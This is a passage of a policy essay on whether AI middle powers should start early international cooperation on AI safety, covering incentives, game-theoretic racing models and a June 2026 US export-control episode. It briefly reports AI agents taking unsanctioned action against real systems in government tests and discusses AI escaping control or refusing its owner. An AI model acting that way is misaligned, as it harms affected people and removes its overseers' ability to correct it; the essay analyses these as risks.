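# Middle powers and early international cooperation on AI: incentives, credibility and geopolitical scenarios

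## Which states are middle powers in AI, and where they stand

A middle power is a state with real economic, technological or diplomatic weight that ranks below the great powers. In AI policy, the term usually refers to countries other than the United States and China that have some influence over how people use the most capable AI models, which American and Chinese companies develop. Common examples are Britain, France, India, Japan, Canada and Singapore. These states will be affected by what the two leading AI powers build, but none of them can match it or stop it alone. One proposal is for them to begin international cooperation on AI risks early, without waiting for the United States and China.

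### The technology and the dangers

The systems in question are general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of computing power, supplied by very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations, found that more computing power still improves models' performance, both during training and when a finished model works through intermediate steps before answering.

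A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Many developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter these open-weight models without the developer's permission. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. No developer has built it, and experts disagree about how soon anyone could.

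Of the four dangers that recur in the debate, misuse is the best documented. Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail, and Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of its use in real cyberattacks. They also note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The evidence for this risk comes mainly from tests. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed nineteen events in July 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The events occurred across ten test runs. They were less serious than a system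 nobody can switch off, but any harm would have fallen on people who had no part in the test.

War and domination by one state are, so far, predictions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists geopolitical instability as a risk alongside human extinction and misuse. If artificial superintelligence (ASI) gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, a rival would have a motive to attack before that lead existed. Middle powers also have to worry about domination without a war. An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes a scenario in which American superintelligence leaves the United States with 99 per cent of world output. The essay offers this figure as an illustration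 and doesn't derive it, but it shows what people who take ASI seriously mean by "domination".

### Competing definitions

Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the idea of a middle power to the sixteenth-century Italian writer Giovanni Botero, and notes that Australian and Canadian diplomats revived it after the Second World War to secure a role for their countries at the United Nations. He finds that there is still no agreed definition, threshold or list of members. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Stuck in the Middle* distinguishes three ways of identifying middle powers: by their resources, by their behaviour in international institutions, and by whether they call themselves middle powers.

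The most obvious way to identify middle powers is to rank states by population, economy or military strength and take the band below the top. Patrick observes that in a world with two dominant powers, this band could include most other members of the G20 group of large economies, Russia among them.

Others define middle powers by their conduct. Higgott (2026) recalls that he, Cooper and Nossal argued that a state becomes a middle power by building coalitions, working through institutions and seeking outcomes from which everyone gains. He now thinks this picture was always too flattering. He describes today's middle powers as pragmatic states that hedge between the great powers issue by issue, and suggests that perhaps only states that nominate themselves should count. Self-description is a weak test, though, because governments choose labels for reasons of prestige. *Rethinking middle powers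 as a category of practice* describes the label as a way for status-anxious states with no real prospect of becoming great powers to distinguish themselves.

A newer definition is based on alignment. *Middle Powers*, the framework by O'Sullivan, Mitter and Yusuf for a Harvard research project, defines a middle power as a state that has positioned itself between the United States and China without fully committing to either, and that has some capacity to influence global issues.

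Writers on AI policy use the term more narrowly. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rules give it some leverage over how others deploy models. They count a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if no developer headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold borrowed from Californian law. The London policy institute Chatham House, in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), instead counts countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence its development, use and governance.

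Six cases show how much the choice matters. The last column gives ranks from the 2024 Global AI Index, a commercial ranking of national AI capacity that Chatham House reproduces.

| | G20 member, the pool Patrick starts from | Case study for O'Sullivan and colleagues | In the AI sample of Schwab and colleagues | AI capacity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | 4th |
| France | Yes | No | Yes, as a boundary case | 5th |
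| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10th |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes | 20th |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes | 3rd |
| Taiwan | No | No | Yes | Not listed |

Britain and France have the resources, but Patrick expects both to resist the label because they are former great powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council. India may resist it too, because it sees itself as a future great power. The positions of Britain and France in AI are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is based in London, so Britain hosts "no frontier developer" only if the laboratory is assigned to its American owner. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, assigns it that way when it counts models by organisation. France has Mistral, which trains and releases general-purpose models. Outside estimates put the computing power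 used to train them below the Californian threshold, but a larger training run could move France out of the category.

Singapore is too small to qualify as a middle power on most measures of size, but only the United States and China rank above it in AI capacity. The United Arab Emirates is hard to classify by alignment. O'Sullivan and colleagues place it between the United States and China, while Chatham House says it has picked the American side. Taiwan would be hard to count as a middle power based on diplomatic conduct, since most governments do not recognise it and it has no seat at the United Nations. Schwab and colleagues include it because it enacts and enforces its own AI rules, and the world's most important chip manufacturer is Taiwanese.

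The narrow usage works best for questions about AI because it picks out what all six states have in common, the need to govern models that foreign companies build. But it leaves out a state's relations with the United States and China, which matter a good deal in deciding which states could bring others into negotiations.

### The gap in scale

Private investors put about $286 billion into American AI in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money, so the true ratio is smaller than the 23 to 1 these figures imply. In 2024, private investment in AI was $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, one of the stronger middle powers, according to Chatham House.

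Spending on physical infrastructure is larger still. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the latest guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to get $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026. This includes about $220 billion from Amazon and about $170 billion from Microsoft, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same figures for those two firms. The four firms together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. Not all of this spending is on AI, since roughly a third of Amazon's spending that quarter went to parts of the company other than its cloud business.

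European governments spend far less. Stanford HAI estimates their public AI contracts at about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain, $505 million from Germany and $320 million from France. Recent plans are bigger. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large AI computing centres. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors. The full €30 billion would equal about two weeks of spending by the four American firms.

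Model development is similarly concentrated. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. Brookings cites a later count from South Korea's science ministry of 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. Both counts rely on a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, so they indicate a general pattern but are not exhaustive.

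Money does not translate directly into AI capability. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. China seems to have stayed close with far less private capital, but it also has a vast state effort and produces dozens of notable models a year, so its example offers middle powers limited encouragement. South Korea comes closest among the middle powers, but Brookings judges that its models are still not on a par with the best American and Chinese ones.

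### Four national strategies

Most middle powers have responded with plans for "sovereign AI", which Chatham House defines as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Its researchers consider complete independence unattainable and describe four less ambitious options.

A state can specialise by making itself indispensable at one point in the supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which manufactures almost all leading AI chips. A state that specialises needs to invest heavily and make a good guess about which niche will matter in ten years. It also needs to be willing to keep what it has built. Chatham House considers Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, for around $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain.

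A middle power can also align with one leader in return for access and protection. The Emirates brought capital and cheap energy to the American side and obtained a huge data centre and access to advanced models. This kind of alignment leaves a country exposed to the leader's decisions. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls. Brookings cites the episode as proof that such risks are no longer abstract.

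States that want neither course can pool resources with their peers, as the EU does with shared supercomputers, joint research and common rules. Pooling requires trust and discipline among the members, and EU countries still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies. The fourth course is hedging, which means working with several suppliers to avoid depending on any one. Japan uses American chips and cloud services alongside its own Japanese-language models, and Chatham House thinks the approach also suits Singapore. Hedging requires a lot of technical skill, and it can make every supplier's government suspicious. In Chatham House's assessment, none of the four courses guarantees full sovereignty.

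### Cooperation for capability and cooperation for safety

All four strategies concern a country's share of AI's benefits and its freedom of action, but none would stop a dangerous model built abroad from causing harm at home. Even if Singapore hedged perfectly, for example, it would be as exposed to an engineered pandemic as any other country.

Much of what people call middle-power cooperation on AI has the same limit, because it aims to build capability. Brookings calls for Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool computing power and public purchasing, with a focus on industrial AI. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes small groups of states with complementary strengths in the supply chain. Such schemes can benefit their members even if no other state joins, and the members can keep most of the gains.

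Cooperation for safety limits what developers may build or release and creates ways to check that they comply. Scher and colleagues propose a far-reaching agreement of this kind, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. A safer world benefits outsiders as much as members, which tempts states to free ride by enjoying the protection without sharing the burden. Rules that bind only middle powers would also cover almost no one who trains frontier models. Schwab and colleagues, who study only risk mitigation, concede that how AI's benefits are shared is a more pressing question for many governments.

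The two aims can reinforce each other, since a country with its own computing power and experts can better test models and verify promises. They can also conflict. Forethought advises middle powers to help the United States beat China and demand continued access to frontier AI in return. That might protect their place in the world economy, but it would also strengthen one side of the race that safety agreements are meant to slow.

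### The claim

The claim examined here is that middle powers, especially those on tolerable terms with the leading AI powers, have stronger reasons than the leaders to seek tight cooperation on safety early, and that some of them can credibly start it. "Tight" means binding duties, checks on compliance and penalties for breaking the rules. "Early" means before any state has a decisive lead in AI and before the United States and China have joined.

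The argument about incentives is that a state with little prospect of winning the AI race should give up less by agreeing to limits on it, and may have more to fear from its outcome. Credibility is a separate matter, because a government can badly want an agreement and still fail to persuade others that it will keep its word or that it isn't just seeking an advantage. The case for moving early could also look quite different if rivalry between the United States and China hardens, if the two make a deal without consulting other countries, or if the world splits into several blocs.

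## How hostility between states changes the value of cooperation

The claim about early cooperation gives special weight to middle powers on tolerable terms with the United States and China. "Tolerable terms" needs a stricter definition because trade and security relations can differ. A state can buy most of its technology from a country it fears, or have years of trade disputes with a country it would never fight.

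### What less adversarial ties are

Two states have less adversarial ties when neither sees force against the other as a realistic option and neither expects the other to turn gains in wealth or technology into a military threat. Hostility is a matter of degree and is specific to each pair of states. The definition refers to what governments believe because, as Jervis points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are.

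Hostility is easily confused with dependence, formal alliance and neutrality. Dependence is what a state would lose if another state cut off trade, technology or protection. A formal alliance is a treaty commitment to give military help. Neutrality is a policy of staying out of other states' wars, though a neutral state may still fear one of the countries fighting. None of the five states below is neutral in that strict sense. Their placings are rough, and a government may see its own position differently.

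| | Hostility with the US | Hostility with China | Alliance with either | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Low, despite tariffs and annexation talk | Moderate, after disputes over detentions and trade | US | US trade and defence |
| Japan | Low | High, over islands and Taiwan | US | US defence, Chinese trade |
| India | Low, with trade disputes | High, over the border | None | Russian arms, Chinese components, US technology |
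| Singapore | Low | Low | None | Trade with both, US arms |
| Russia | High | Low for now | None | Chinese trade |

Canada shows why the distinctions matter. It belongs to NATO and runs a joint air-defence command with the United States. In 2025 President Trump nonetheless put tariffs on Canadian goods and repeatedly said that Canada should become the 51st American state. War remained very unlikely, so hostility as defined here stayed fairly low. The United States could apply pressure because Canada depends on it to buy most of its exports.

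Russia's war against Ukraine has left it openly hostile to the United States and most American allies. Of the five, only Singapore has low hostility with both leading AI powers. Japan and India are each on good terms with one and have a territorial dispute with the other, so the condition of "tolerable terms with both" is hard to meet.

### Relative gains

In a well-known paper, *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argues that a state will turn down, leave or limit an arrangement that favours its partner, even if this means giving up large gains of its own. Grieco is a realist, and realism is a school of international relations that starts from the absence of any authority above states. With nobody to protect them, states worry that a partner who gains more from a deal will be stronger in a later conflict.

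Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines the formula in which Grieco expressed this idea:

U = V − k(W − V)

The value of a deal to a state can be written as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. If a deal has V = 3 and W = 5, a state on relaxed terms with its partner, with k = 0.5, gets U = 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 and signs. A rival with k = 2 gets U = 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and refuses, although the deal would leave it 3 better off in absolute terms. At k = 1.5 the penalty for the gap exactly cancels the gain, and above that the state refuses.

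Dividing the gains differently could make the deal acceptable to both states. Suppose both have the same k and can split the total gain of 8 however they like. With k = 0.5, each will accept any split that gives it more than 2. With k = 2, each needs more than 3.2, and as k rises further, the smallest acceptable share approaches 4, an equal split. Rivals can still cooperate, but only if they divide the gains almost equally. In AI, they would struggle to agree on what counts as an equal division, because neither side knows how much a shared technique will help the other's models.

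In Grieco's account, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains (k) is higher towards an old adversary than towards an ally, but it never falls to zero. Lieshout accepts the basic idea but argues that a state should also compare a deal with what would happen without one. It may tolerate an ally's much larger gain if the alliance saves it from destruction.

This correction matters a great deal for AI safety. If an agreement prevents a disaster that would have reduced each side's payoff by 10, the gains in the example become 13 and 15. The gap is still 2, so U rises to 9 even for the rival with k = 2. This result holds only if both governments believe the disaster could happen and expect it to hurt them about equally.

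Lieshout also argues that when states differ greatly in power, they care less about which of them gains more from an agreement. An agreement that helped the United States slightly more than Singapore would not change the military balance between them, but the same gap between the United States and China could matter.

### How many states there are, and whether they might fight

Duncan Snidal's reply to Grieco argues that relative gains matter less when there are many states. If there are only two, whatever position one gains, the other loses. But a state with many potential partners that refuses a deal because its partner would gain more also falls behind all the others that are making deals.

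A simple calculation in Grieco's notation, much cruder than Snidal's proof, illustrates the effect. In it, the rival with k = 2 compares its gain with the average gain of 19 other states, including its partner, instead of with its partner's gain alone. If the partner is the only one of the 19 to gain, the average is 5/19, or about 0.26, and U rises from −1 to about 8.5.

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions allow him to avoid the realist argument, and Snidal responds with a further proof that does not need them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, also rejects Snidal's result, arguing that it depends on two inaccurate assumptions.

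Taking an average is also questionable, because governments do not watch all other states equally. The US government pays far more attention to China's progress in AI than to Brazil's. Snidal accepts that relative gains can still shape cooperation where a few states matter most, and in frontier AI only two do. His argument therefore applies better to cooperation among middle powers than to cooperation between the United States and China.

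Robert Powell traces the worry about a partner's larger gains to the possibility of war. Such gains are dangerous if the partner could use them to attack, and much less so if fighting would do the attacker more harm than good. The same two states might therefore ignore unequal gains in one decade and refuse them in the next. A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), explains that on this view k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, is a result of the security situation, and the realists had mistaken an effect for a cause. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other sources of this sensitivity. Canada's recent experience supports Grieco, since a stronger neighbour can apply economic pressure without any prospect of war.

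The blog post goes further and treats every bargain over something worth fighting for as dividing a dollar, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In 1993, for example, China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their border, which China had largely imposed in 1962. Whatever goodwill followed, China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted.

A limit on AI training would hold every country near its present rank. Two states can both be fully safe from an engineered pandemic, whereas permission to train the largest models is worth more to a state when its rivals lack it. A safety agreement has to deal with both kinds of benefit.

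### Racing as a trust dilemma

Grieco's formula describes how one state judges one deal. In a race, each side also has to guess what the other will do. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) model the choice between racing to ASI and holding back. They assume for the sake of argument, as supporters of an American race believe, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and intent on survival.

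They infer three dangers from these same beliefs. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to overpower the world's armies could also overpower its owner if it escaped control. And the few people in charge of such a system could overthrow their own government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. Each state does best if neither races, but if one races, the other does better by racing too. Jervis calls this structure a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post.

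In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this game to represent the view they oppose. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative, and the columns use different scales.

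| | Trust dilemma of Katzke and Futerman | Prisoner's dilemma of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Their revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Taken at face value, the payoffs in the first column mean that a state needs very little trust in its rival to justify holding back. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude more generally that verification, meaning checks on whether parties keep to an agreement, could be far from perfect and still be enough.

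That lesson depends heavily on the zero in the third row. A state that expects the winner to leave it alone can keep the figure near zero. But if a government regards domination by its rival as a catastrophe and puts it at −50, holding back is the better choice only when p is above 86 per cent. Hostility therefore raises the confidence a state needs before it holds back. Jervis likewise names the fear of being exploited as the strongest driver of the security dilemma.

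An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how a careful government could still choose to race. The United States puts the chance of losing control of its own ASI at 10 per cent, and the chance that China will build ASI if America does not at 20 per cent. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Holding back would be safer only if checks or promises could bring the chance of China building ASI below 10 per cent.

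Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoffs to racing for two reasons. A mutual race would be more dangerous than supporters of racing admit, and a lone racer might never gain a decisive advantage, because rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. With these lower payoffs, racing alone is only as good as mutual restraint, but racing is still better than restraint if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would race. The case against racing therefore depends on their further argument that a state's own restraint makes its rivals less likely to race.

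Repetition often helps in games like these, because a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma in the blog post on absolute and relative gains, each player loses 3 in total if both always cooperate and 15 if both always defect. According to the post, this reasoning fails if one player can eliminate the other, because there is then no next round. The same problem arises in a race for a decisive strategic advantage.

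### Whether governments see the danger

The trust dilemma arises only if governments see both the military advantage of ASI and the danger of losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman assume without argument that they do. A government that believes in the advantage but expects ASI to be easy to control will prefer winning the race to mutual restraint, so its payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. One such government is enough to start a race, because a well-informed rival that expects it to race will race too. Jervis likewise says that a hunter may leave the stag hunt because another "might not understand the situation". A government that sees neither the advantage nor the danger will not race to ASI, but it also has no reason to sign a treaty against it.

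The evidence on what governments believe is mixed. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. That November, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published the weights of many frontier models. That description is already out of date. In June 2026, the US government treated access to frontier AI as a security matter when it issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models.

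These episodes show that governments take particular risks seriously. The trust dilemma requires leaders to believe something stronger, that winning the race could itself destroy the winner. The episodes don't establish that leaders in Washington or Beijing believe this.

### Safety work that rivals can share

Rivals can cooperate on some things before they settle these questions. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the design was simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

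*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for comparable opportunities for cooperation in AI. For each area, it considers whether joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Field | Example | Why rivals might share it | Main danger |
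|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Checks a claim without improving the model | Inspectors see sensitive equipment, or a partner plants a hidden flaw |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Writes down what both sides already know | States bend the rules to suit their own firms |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre | Makes research results easier to compare | The same computers can run dangerous research |
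| Evaluations | Joint tests of what a model can do | Lets countries build on each other's results | Tests of weapons or hacking skills reveal secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though much depends on the details. Partners who develop verification tools could publish the code and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. Two governments could also test models together for false or biased content at little risk, but testing for skill in cyberattacks may require information about a country's own defences. Testing methods can be sensitive too, because a technique that draws out a model's best performance for an evaluation can also make a rival's models more useful.

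Bucknall and colleagues rank the fields only by risk and leave the benefits for others to study. A shared definition of an incident is safe partly because it gives away little. Of the two fields where cooperation is easier, verification research looks more valuable, since a trust dilemma depends on each side's confidence that the other is holding back.

Using verification tools is harder than developing them. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing other military secrets, and Katzke and Futerman cite research that attributes the rarity of arms control to this trade-off. They consider AI in general a poor candidate for arms control because its military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. They are more hopeful about artificial superintelligence (ASI), because it would need enormous, conspicuous data centres. They would have less reason for hope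 if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far less computing power.

Despite their countries' rivalry, American and Chinese scientists work together on AI more than scientists from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and cooperation between the two governments has been much more limited.

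### Low hostility and the wish to cooperate

States that are less hostile to each other can cooperate more easily. They can tolerate unequal gains, accept less proof before signing an agreement, and share tests that rivals would keep to themselves. The American and British AI safety institutes, for example, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Low hostility also gives a state time. Jervis observes that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of defecting out of fear. If Canada and Japan agreed to limit AI training and one of them cheated, the other would have little reason to fear conquest.

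A government that can cooperate at little risk may still not want to. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain's island position allowed it to wait until a disturbance on the Continent became dangerous, but Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not. Jervis notes that Austria wanted the Congress system, through which the great powers managed their disputes, to be relatively tight, while Britain preferred a looser one. Because Britain was safer, it could trust the others with less risk and had less use for binding rules.

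A middle power on good terms with Washington may reason as Britain did, or rely on the United States for its safety. Grieco's formula allows for this. The coefficient k multiplies only the gap between the two states' gains, so lowering k reduces the penalty for that gap but does not increase V, the state's own gain. If a government sees no gain for itself in an agreement, V is zero, and the agreement is worth nothing to it even if k is also zero.

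## Why middle powers may gain most from an agreement

Five premises lead to the conclusion that middle powers do have something to gain from an agreement, and more than the leading AI powers have:

1. American or Chinese developers will build frontier AI.
2. Its worst harms will cross borders.
3. A middle power can neither win the AI race nor stop it alone.
4. Relying on one of the leaders as a patron is a poor bet.
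5. A joint agreement would improve a middle power's prospects.

Much of the support for the third and fourth premises comes from *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a paper by the AI safety organisation Conjecture. It models how states would behave if no international agreement prevented the development of dangerous AI.

### Premise 1: American or Chinese developers will build frontier AI

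The United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Conjecture expects their lead to grow once AI does most AI research, because the developer with the best model will then improve its models fastest. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* raises the same possibility and expresses doubt about whether national control of AI is more than a "pipe dream" for middle powers.

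The best objection is that middle powers could build a frontier model together. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes on AI and geopolitics, has come to favour this. In an interview that Tom Reed wrote up, Leicht estimates it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Rich countries could afford that, but AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that Meta alone is investing $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and that Meta's models still fall short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

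Current plans also commit much less to AI than Leicht's. The European Commission's technological sovereignty package of June 2026 has a target of €422 billion (about $490 billion), but this is spread over a decade and also covers chips, data centres, cloud services and software. The Commission has not decided who will pay. The premise therefore seems likely to hold for the next few years, the period that matters for early cooperation. If a joint project did succeed, it would add another competitor to the race.

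### Premise 2: The worst harms will cross borders

Cyberattacks are the clearest case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that access went first to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. Hospitals and banks in other countries run the same software, so their systems had the same flaws, but they lacked the tool for finding them. The EU obtained access about two months later.

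Leicht thinks misuse could hit middle powers first, because their citizens are rich enough to be worth robbing or blackmailing and their governments have paid less attention to AI. With ASI, location would offer no protection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether, and that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the system of independent states with a hierarchy.

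A country can limit some foreign dangers through measures at home, such as patching its software, securing its data centres and making laboratories screen orders for dangerous biological material. These measures reduce the damage from cyberattacks and perhaps from engineered pandemics, but they would do little against an AI system that nobody could control.

Harm that crosses borders complicates the argument. A pandemic or a runaway AI would also kill Americans and Chinese, so every state has a reason to want limits. Middle powers have a stronger reason only because they have less to gain from accepting the danger. The United States can weigh the risk of disaster against the benefits of coming first, whereas Canada has no prospect of coming first.

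### Premise 3: A middle power can neither win the race nor stop it alone

Conjecture considers two ways a single middle power might stop a superpower's AI project. Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea could withhold equipment that AI developers need. This would delay the superpowers, but Conjecture expects them to build their own supply chains within a few years. Britain or France could instead threaten to use nuclear weapons, but the threat would be hard to believe because no clear line separates an acceptable AI project from an intolerable one, and a nuclear response cannot start small and escalate gradually.

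The obvious objection is that a delay of two or three years could decide the race if it is close and AI is improving quickly. The few states that control part of the supply chain would then have more power than the premise allows. Most middle powers have no such control. Leicht says that using it would be economically suicidal for those that do, though he adds that a desperate government might do it anyway.

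Some governments have hoped to influence foreign developers through the size of their markets. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht is sceptical of this approach. He argues that laws relying on market size work best when officials settle the details before politicians and the public take notice. AI now attracts a great deal of attention, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies. Leicht therefore accepts the third premise and goes further, doubting that middle powers could restrain the leaders even by acting together.

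### Premise 4: Relying on a patron is a poor bet

A state that can neither win nor stop the AI race can still back one of the superpowers in it, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the Vassal's Wager. In the paper's model, the race ends when one superpower gains permanent dominance, when people lose control of the AI, or when a superpower facing permanent defeat attacks while it still can.

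The wager pays off only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's sovereignty, even though the ally could not resist it. All four conditions may be unlikely to hold together even if each is likely on its own. The probabilities in the table are invented, only to show how they combine. Each is the chance that a condition holds if those to its left do.

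| Assumption | Patron wins | Keeps control | Avoids major war | Respects ally | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| The risks are small | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| A comfortable lead makes the race safer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| A hurried win alarms the rival | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.09 |

In the starting case, the ally has about a 17 per cent chance of coming out well (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). If the dangers are small, the chance rises to 41 per cent, limited mostly by the risk that the patron loses. The wager is a good one for a government that believes the dangers are small and gives its patron a 90 per cent chance of winning, because its chance of coming out well is then 73 per cent.

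The last two rows show what happens if the risks are linked. A patron well ahead of its rival could spend longer on testing, so the conditions might tend to hold at the same time. But a patron might also win by cutting corners on safety, and in Conjecture's model a visible lead provokes the rival to attack. Nobody knows whether these effects are stronger than the first.

Neutral states face the same risks of war and runaway AI, so a low figure is not in itself a reason against choosing a patron. Suppose a neutral state does not mind who wins, and any winner would respect it with a probability of 0.3. Its chance of a good outcome is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3, again about 17 per cent. Choosing a patron can improve how the winner treats a state, but it does very little to prevent loss of control or war.

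Chatham House suggests a more favourable view of patrons in its work on sovereign AI, calling the United Arab Emirates, which traded capital and energy for American technology, "a valued partner, not a vassal state". This is a fair objection as long as the patron needs what the ally sells, but Conjecture is worried about a patron with ASI, which would no longer need its allies.

A Forethought essay proposes making a lasting promise to middle powers by designing superintelligence to refuse to crush them, whatever its owner orders. According to the essay, this would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to establish that the owner could never retrain the system or switch it off. A system that its owner could never correct or switch off would also meet the usual definition of loss of control.

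### The June 2026 cut-off

There is now some evidence about how the United States treats its allies when it regards a frontier model as a security matter, but none about how a state with ASI would treat its allies.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence programme. The company had recently said it would extend the programme to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and had offered the EU access after weeks of negotiation. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

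Three days later, at 1 p.m. Washington time, officials contacted Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to an Axios report relayed in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). A formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive cited national security without giving details and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

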